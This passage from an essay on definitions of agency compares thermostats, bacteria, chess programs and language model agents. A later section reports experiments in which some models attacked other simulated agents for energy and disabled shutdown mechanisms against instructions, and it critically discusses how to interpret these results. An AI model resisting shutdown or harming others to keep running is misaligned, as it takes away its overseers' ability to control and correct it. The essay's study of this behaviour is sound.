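These examples show that people must make choices before they apply a definition. Abel and colleagues also claim that these choices are arbitrary, which is less clear. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference too, but two trains that collide in one frame collide in every frame. Some frames may likewise be better than others for explaining what a system does. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, and they leave a formal proof of their thesis to future work.

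Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then belong to a perspective and not to the system. They look for it in how a system handles information, whatever the system is made of, and distinguish three classes:

- **Class I** systems only scale their input or add noise to it, so we could work out the input from the output.
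- **Class II** systems transform the input by a fixed rule, and may have a memory.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class is not enough.

Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. By their definition, such a thermostat should be in Class II, because if we know only that the heating is on, we can tell that the room is cold but not how cold.

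A language model agent is harder to classify. Its network's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so we can describe it as a fixed rule with a growing memory, which is Class II. But what it has already read changes how it responds to the next message, so we can also describe its rule as changing, which is Class III. The classification therefore depends on how the analyst chooses to describe the mechanism, even though the method was meant to replace judgements about outward behaviour with facts about the mechanism.

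### Three conditions for minimal agency

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition that connects agency with self-maintenance. It has three conditions:

1. **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of its own activity, and its surroundings do not merely push it about.
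3. **Normativity:** the system regulates its activity by a norm, so it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

Abel and colleagues divide the last condition into having a goal and adapting to reach it. They treat the boundary as something an observer draws, but Barandiaran and colleagues wanted the system to produce its own. A bacterium builds and repairs its membrane whether or not anyone observes it. This gives us a reason to prefer one boundary to others, so the argument from frames is weaker for organisms than for machines.

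A thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it switches on a heater that has its own energy supply. It fails the others, because a factory made its casing and its owner chose the temperature. A chess programme doesn't produce its own boundary either, and it can lose only by the rules of a game that people invented.

It is hard to say what the individual is in a language model agent. Copies of one network can serve thousands of users at once, so the agent might be the network, a single conversation, or the conversation together with its tools. None of these makes or repairs itself the way a cell does.

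In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) concludes that no algorithm is or will become an agent. He gives three reasons. Organisms manufacture themselves, so their first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it to them. A language model, in his view, always serves a goal its makers chose, which is to complete phrases. Second, an organism's physical and symbolic sides are inseparable, while engineers design computers to keep software apart from hardware. Third, organisms live in a "large world" full of ambiguous problems, whereas an algorithm has only its instructions, data and computing environment, in which everything is already well defined.

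The argument about goals depends on what "from outside" means. A bacterium did not choose its tendency to swim toward sugar either, since natural selection produced it. Jaeger can reply that this tendency now serves the bacterium, while an algorithm's goal serves someone else. But as with the homing missile, whom a goal benefits does not determine whether the system has one.

A trained system also need not have the goal it was trained for. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people want many things that have nothing to do with descendants. A network trained to complete phrases could similarly acquire other goals. We need experiments to find out whether it has, because knowing how it was trained does not settle the question.

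### Goals without metabolism

Other definitions of agency do not mention metabolism. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They illustrate this with a choice between walking to work and taking the bus. Suppose that the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and that walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 when it is dry. The expected value of walking is

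0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

so an agent that expects more than −3 from the bus will take the bus.

This is close to the view that a goal requires an inner representation. A thermostat fails because it applies a fixed rule to the current temperature without comparing alternatives. The chess programme passes within its game because it represents the board, compares moves and plays the best one it finds.

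Language model agents are a less certain case. Adlam and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that any system that can carry out long goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate model of its environment. If so, an agent that reliably completes such tasks meets the first condition, but occasional success would not show that it does.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) treats agents as systems that things can be "up to". What is up to an agent depends on its abilities and its environment, and its actions can change both what it can do and what is possible next. On this view, giving a language model tools could matter a great deal, because the model can then change the conditions it will later act in.

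Adlam and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only correct concept of agency, so their view need not contradict Jaeger's. Both could be right if "agency" can mean either the ability to choose between alternatives or having something at stake in the result. The chess programme would be an agent only in the first sense, and a bacterium perhaps only in the second.

Machines might also acquire the biological kind of agency. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Jaeger that current systems pursue goals that others assign, but thinks engineers could build machines that gather their own energy and reproduce. Such machines could do great harm with very little intelligence, as invasive species do. He proposes standards to prevent machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to detect agents that arise by accident. He also speculates,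 without offering evidence, that such agents may already exist on the internet.

A machine might also maintain itself indirectly. For example, a language model agent might earn money online and use it to rent the computers it runs on. It would then help to produce the conditions of its own existence, although people would still build and repair the hardware. Humans also depend on others for food and shelter, but a person's body continually rebuilds itself from that food, whereas the agent would only pay others to maintain its parts. A supporter of closure of constraints could therefore say that the self-maintaining system is the whole economy around the agent.

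### Levin's continuum

Michael Levin, whose flatworm experiments Babcock and McShea cite, rejects a sharp line between agents and everything else. In 2022 he proposed arranging systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. We have to alter the parts of a mechanical clock, but we can give a thermostat a new target, train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with reasons. Levin also compares systems by how far the largest goal they can pursue extends in space and time.

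A thermostat's goal concerns one room at the present moment, and a chess program's goal concerns 64 squares until the end of the game. A language model agent can work for hours on a project that involves computers in several countries, and a sentence of explanation may change its plan. By these measures it ranks far above a bacterium, which compares concentrations over a few seconds. But ranking them on a single scale would hide the fact that the bacterium maintains itself and the language model does not.

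An advantage of Levin's approach is that researchers can test where a system falls on the scale by finding out which ways of influencing it work. But Adlam and colleagues report that Levin (2024) counts even a memory as an agent, because a traumatic memory can preserve itself in the brain despite a person's attempts to suppress it. They consider this too far from the agency involved in deliberate choice to be useful for their purposes.

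Two other views that allow for degrees of agency have surprising implications for machines. On Babcock and McShea's account, a thing has more agency the less it is controlled from outside, so a language model agent that ignored its instructions would have more agency than one that followed them. On Whitehead's account, every elementary event in a computer has an aim, but the computer as a whole, like a stone, need not have one.

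### Survival-like behaviour in language model agents

If self-maintenance is a mark of agency, it matters whether language model agents try to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when staying still and 2 when moving, and died when it ran out. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack another agent, which killed it and took its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

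In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. Even if they stayed still, each would last only 20 steps. The researchers ran this test with their usual instructions and with instructions that called the situation a game. In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either by a safe path or through deadly poison. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or followed the instruction.

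| Model | Attacked, usual instructions | Attacked, "game" | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

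One agent told its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. But the results vary too much between models to show a general instinct. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials under the usual instructions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always obeyed, even when this meant entering the poison.

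The samples are probably small as well. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the usual instructions and in one of six when the situation was a game. If that change had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

The models may instead be reproducing patterns from human writing. In many stories and games, characters who are running out of supplies fight over what is left. The word "game" changed GPT-4o's behavior even though the rules and the amounts of energy stayed the same, which seems to support this explanation. However, the word made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior, and a creature that really wanted to live would also worry less about dying in a game.

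When an agent "dies" in the simulation, the language model behind it is unharmed and can immediately play another. The model may be writing a character who wants to live, as a novelist can. A better test would keep the same rules but replace words such as "energy", "die" and "attack" with neutral ones. If the attacks stopped, they must have depended on what people usually write about such situations.

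The two explanations partly overlap, because Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to the training text. A habit that reliably keeps an agent running counts as goal-directed on a behavioural definition, even if the model learned it from novels. On a self-maintenance definition, the habit does not give the model a purpose of its own, because it preserves a character rather than anything the model needs.

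Another weakness of the treasure test is that an agent may avoid the poison in order to complete its task, since a dead agent cannot bring back treasure. The same uncertainty affects later work. In September 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported on models that were solving simple problems when they learned that their computer would soon shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. This happened in up to 97 per cent of runs in some versions of the test, but the rate depended strongly on the wording.

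A mathematical result from MacDermott and colleagues explains why such behaviour is hard to interpret. If an agent's choice affects whether it finishes its task only by affecting whether it stays switched on, the agent will score at least as high on their measure for the goal of staying on as for the goal of finishing. Researchers therefore cannot use the measure to show that staying on is only a means of finishing. To find out, they would need to change the situation, for example by making the task succeed only if the agent lets itself be switched off.

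These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But Jonas's contrast between machines and organisms still applies to most of the systems that Ferreira described in 2026, since they run only when something outside starts them.

### Two proposals from 2026

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a general theory that separates four properties:

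- **Autonomy:** a system rebuilds the structures that make its own activity possible.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends to maintain whatever keeps it viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it measures, what it can do and the norms by which it succeeds or fails.

They reject three common approaches to defining agency. Treating agency as a basic feature of life leaves its origin unexplained. Accounts based on stable behaviour or on the free energy principle are too broad, because they also cover things such as flames and power grids.

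Time is central to López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory because the parts of an organism decay and must be replaced at different rates. A cell must make new enzymes before too many old ones fail, so in their view a system that rebuilds itself already has a simple form of anticipation. A chess programme looks much further ahead than a cell, but nothing it anticipates affects whether it continues to exist. A language model agent can plan for a failure of the computer it runs on, but it does not continually rebuild that computer.

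The theory therefore explains why a machine can resemble an agent in one respect and not in another. López-Díaz and Gershenson present the four properties as a partial order, so systems need not acquire them in one fixed sequence, and they offer provisional signs that researchers could use to test for each. However, they define goal-directedness by what keeps a system viable. Under this definition, a chess programme's pursuit of checkmate would not be goal-directed, which differs greatly from ordinary usage.

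Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, starts from personal assistants instead of cells. His theory requires five things of an agent: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters at the moment, constraints on what it may do, and feedback. A system that completely lacks any of them is not an agent. The thermostat probably fails because it cannot weigh one concern against another, which a good assistant must do constantly. If a warning from work, messages about a school event and a health alert arrive together, the assistant has to decide which to mention now and which can wait.

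Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if it does not act under a mandate, which is authority to act for someone who can withdraw it. A programme that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous by this definition, while one that writes code for a customer is a delegated agent. The distinction does not depend on where the agent's goals come from, whereas Jaeger holds that a system whose goals come from outside is not an agent at all.

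The mandate is useful for deciding who is responsible for a system. It is less useful for deciding whether the system has ends of its own, because a customer who cancels the mandate could turn a delegated agent into an autonomous one without changing anything inside it. Ferreira's theory also includes no experiments, so it is better evidence of what designers want from agents than of what current agents are.

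### Agency and moral status

None of the definitions of agency settles whether a machine has moral status, which means that it matters morally for its own sake, and some of the researchers explicitly avoid inferring moral status from agency. Kagan and colleagues hold that we should describe two systems in the same terms if they process information in the same way, whatever they are made of. They add that this does not make the systems morally equivalent, which may depend on which properties each has and how many. They also warn that people who mistake imitation for agency may hold machines responsible for their actions, or give them moral protection, without good reason.

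Jaeger goes further, arguing that because algorithms are not agents, they do not think as animals do and cannot become conscious, so we should treat them as tools. This argument also assumes that only something that manufactures itself can be conscious. A person who accepts his account of agency could still reject that assumption.

The opposite inference, from agency to moral status, also needs another step. If starvation is bad for a bacterium, then the bacterium has a good of its own, but few people think they wrong bacteria by boiling water. A chess programme compares alternatives and chooses the best, yet its scores for positions are only numbers, and we have no reason to think it minds losing. Anyone arguing that a language model agent has moral status would have to show that it has more than goals, perhaps that it can feel or that its existence can go well or badly for it.
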